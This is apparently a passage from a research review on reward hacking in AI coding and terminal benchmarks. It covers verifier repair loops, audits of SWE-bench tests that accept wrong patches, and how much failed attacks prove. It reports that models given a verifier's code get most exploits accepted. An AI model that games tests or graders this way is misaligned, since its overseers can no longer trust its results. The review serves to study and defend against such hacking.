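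In one task, the agent had to build a command-line program that classifies images. A proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the fresh solver wrote a program with an extra file that the repair no longer copied to the verifier. The system rejected the repair, and the fixer added the file to the list of files to copy while keeping the new checks.

The researchers repaired the verifiers with smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and, on KernelBench, GPT-5.6 Terra. They then tested the verifiers with three stronger models. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per task in each column. SETA is a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks.

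| Benchmark | Stage | Honest attempts accepted | Attacks without help accepted | Attacks with known exploits accepted | Attacks with the verifier's code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, 102 tasks | Before | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| | After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| | After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | Before | 98.7% | 93.1% | 67.9% | 98.1% |
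| | After separation | 100% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 92.5% |
| | After the loop | 98.1% | 0% | 0% | 81.1% |
| SETA, 155 tasks | Before | 95.3% | 90.1% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| | After separation | 96.3% | 62.8% | 39.1% | 95.1% |
| | After the loop | 90.3% | 35.1% | 15.9% | 74.2% |

On Terminal-Bench and KernelBench, separation alone accounts for most of the improvement against attackers who can't read the verifier. The loop contributes more on SETA and against attackers who can read the verifier. Honest acceptance fell much less than in the June experiment, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 92.5% to 84.5% on SETA.

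The researchers took the known exploits for KernelBench from their own preliminary runs, so the 0% in that column is weaker evidence than a result on outsiders' exploits would be. For the other two benchmarks, they used published exploits.

The model calls for the repairs cost an average of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench. These estimates leave out some calls, including the patch reviews. A cheaper method, which collected attacks first and then made a single repair, cost $0.24 per Terminal-Bench task. When it used the same three checks, the verifiers it produced accepted 24.5% of Opus 5's unaided attacks, twice as many as those produced by the full loop.

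Zeng and colleagues also removed the checks on repairs to see which ones protect honest work:

| Checks on each repair | Honest attempts accepted | Attacks with the verifier's code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| No replay | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| No fresh solve | 91.5% | 73.2% |
| No patch review | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| None | 71.2% | 57.5% |

Removing all three checks lowered honest acceptance by 20 points, far more than chance could explain. Replay was the only check whose removal alone lowered honest acceptance, and with about 306 attempts per row, that 3.6-point drop could be chance. The checks probably overlap, so any two catch most of the bad repairs that the third would have caught. The fresh solve clearly helped with the image classifier, but the averages don't show that it protects honest work when the other two checks are in place.

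### Rajan's audit of coding environments

OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench mostly found tests that reject correct patches. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for wrong patches that the tests accept. The paper has changed considerably since its first version in June 2026:

| Finding | Version 1 (June 2026) | Version 2 | Version 3 (November 2026) |
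|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified tasks that accept a wrong patch, Claude Sonnet 4 attacking | 14 of 49 (28.6%) | 11 of 49 (22.4%) | Unchanged |
| The same, Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacking | Not tested | 57.8%, average of three runs | Unchanged |
| Model-written repair tests that fail on the correct patch | 61.9% | 61.9% | Unchanged |
| Repairs of SWE-bench Verified tasks | 9 of 11, according to a judge | 1 of the 7 vulnerable tasks that the judge called repaired | Unchanged |
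| SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks that accept a wrong patch | Not tested | Not tested | 23 of 100 |

Rajan lowered the first figure after comparing each accepted patch with the reference. On three of the 14 tasks, every supposedly wrong patch that passed was the correct fix, even though the attacker had seen the first 30 lines of the reference and been told not to reproduce it. When Sonnet 5.5 didn't see the reference, 28 of its 91 accepted patches were the correct fix.

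The later versions count a patch as wrong if it behaves differently from the reference on any input in a model-written test script. As with Wang and colleagues' tests of SWE-bench patches, a difference isn't always a mistake. Only 4 of the 49 tasks (8.2%) accepted a Sonnet 4 patch that differed on an input the issue describes. For Sonnet 5.5, the average was 21.8%. The tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so these rates may not hold for all of SWE-bench Verified.

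To repair the benchmark, a language model wrote new tests meant to reject the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the developers' own correct patch, 65 rejected it. One test for Django required a function to decode HTML entities, though the function is meant to encode them.

After those tests were discarded, a judge decided whether each remaining test would catch its target. When Rajan ran the tests, 16 of the 42 approvals that could be checked this way were wrong. Version 1's count of nine repaired tasks had relied on the judge's approvals.

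Version 3 reports much better results for repairs confirmed by running the code. Among attempts from SWE-smith, a public dataset for training coding models, Rajan had found 324 wrong fixes that the tests accepted. For 290 of them (90%), a new test passes on the correct fix and fails on the wrong one. Rajan also obtained such repairs for all 23 vulnerable tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2. These repairs meet both requirements for the known patches, but accepting one correct patch is little evidence that the tests will accept other correct solutions.

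SWE-bench Pro V2 underwent 404 hours of repair before its release. Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task twice, once without seeing the tests and once with them. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it failed an extra test that the reference patch passed. The tests for another 35 tasks accepted patches that Rajan couldn't classify, so the share of tasks vulnerable to Sonnet 5.5 could be from 23% to 58%. This range isn't comparable with the 57.8% for SWE-bench Verified, which is based on more attempts and a looser definition of a wrong patch.

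Even if a task accepts a wrong patch from a deliberate attacker, a model trying to solve the task may rarely submit one. Rajan examined 1,344 accepted patches from five leading models on the DeepSWE leaderboard and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. In *TestJack*, Yao and colleagues rejected a much larger share, 1,545 of 4,487 accepted attempts (34.4%) across five benchmarks, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Rajan gives their figure for DeepSWE alone as 43.5%.

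Much of this gap probably comes from different standards of proof. Rajan confirmed a patch as wrong only if three model reviews agreed, and describes the result as a lower bound. *TestJack* counts a patch as wrong if it fails a single test that a second model considers valid. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) differed from the reference on something the instructions required, a share close to the *TestJack* figure. The models and attempts also differ, so the true rate could lie well inside this range.

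### How much a failed search proves

When a search finds no wrong solution that a verifier accepts, a different searcher, or the same one with more information or attempts, might still find one. On the same 49 tasks, replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5 raised the share found to be vulnerable from 22.4% to 57.8%. Each Sonnet 5.5 run found 28 or 29 vulnerable tasks, but the three runs together found 35.

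Access to the verifier's code can matter even more than which model is attacking. After the repairs to KernelBench, the verifiers accepted none of Opus 5's attacks when it couldn't read their code and 81.1% when it could. At least one of three attacks made with access to the code succeeded on 88.7% of the tasks.

Zeng and colleagues report that Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks without help before the repairs, and that all three of its attempts failed on 201 of these (68.1%) afterward. Three failures are weak evidence that a given task can no longer be exploited. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with a 63% chance of success per attempt would still fail all three 5% of the time.

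Testing graders on deliberately altered outputs can reveal errors that model attacks miss. Rajan altered the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks in known ways and found five graders that accepted clearly wrong results, though no model attack had succeeded on those five tasks. Rajan repaired four of the graders, but the fifth needs an expert to decide how much error is acceptable.

Neither repair loop has been tested in training. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same model generation as the policy will tend to find the same exploits. That may be true at the start of training, but a policy adapts to the thousands of verdicts it receives, and the final attackers in their study received none.

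Both loops also exclude tasks that their solver can't complete. This removed 23 of the 100 Terminal-Bench tasks in the June experiment and was one reason only 155 of 241 SETA tasks remained in the later one. The results therefore provide little evidence about the hardest tasks, where a policy rarely succeeds and false positives have the most influence on its training.

An honest solver's attempts can reveal when a repaired verifier rejects correct solutions, but only for the kinds of solution that solver produces. At round 11 of the June experiment, before any relaxation, the KernelBench verifier's acceptance rate for honest attempts had fallen from 98% to 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 90% to 22% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus usually set up a linear-algebra library in a way that one of the new checks broke, while Gemini usually didn't. A developer who tested the repair only with Gemini would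 have seen a loss of 4 percentage points and released a benchmark that failed most of Opus's correct programs.
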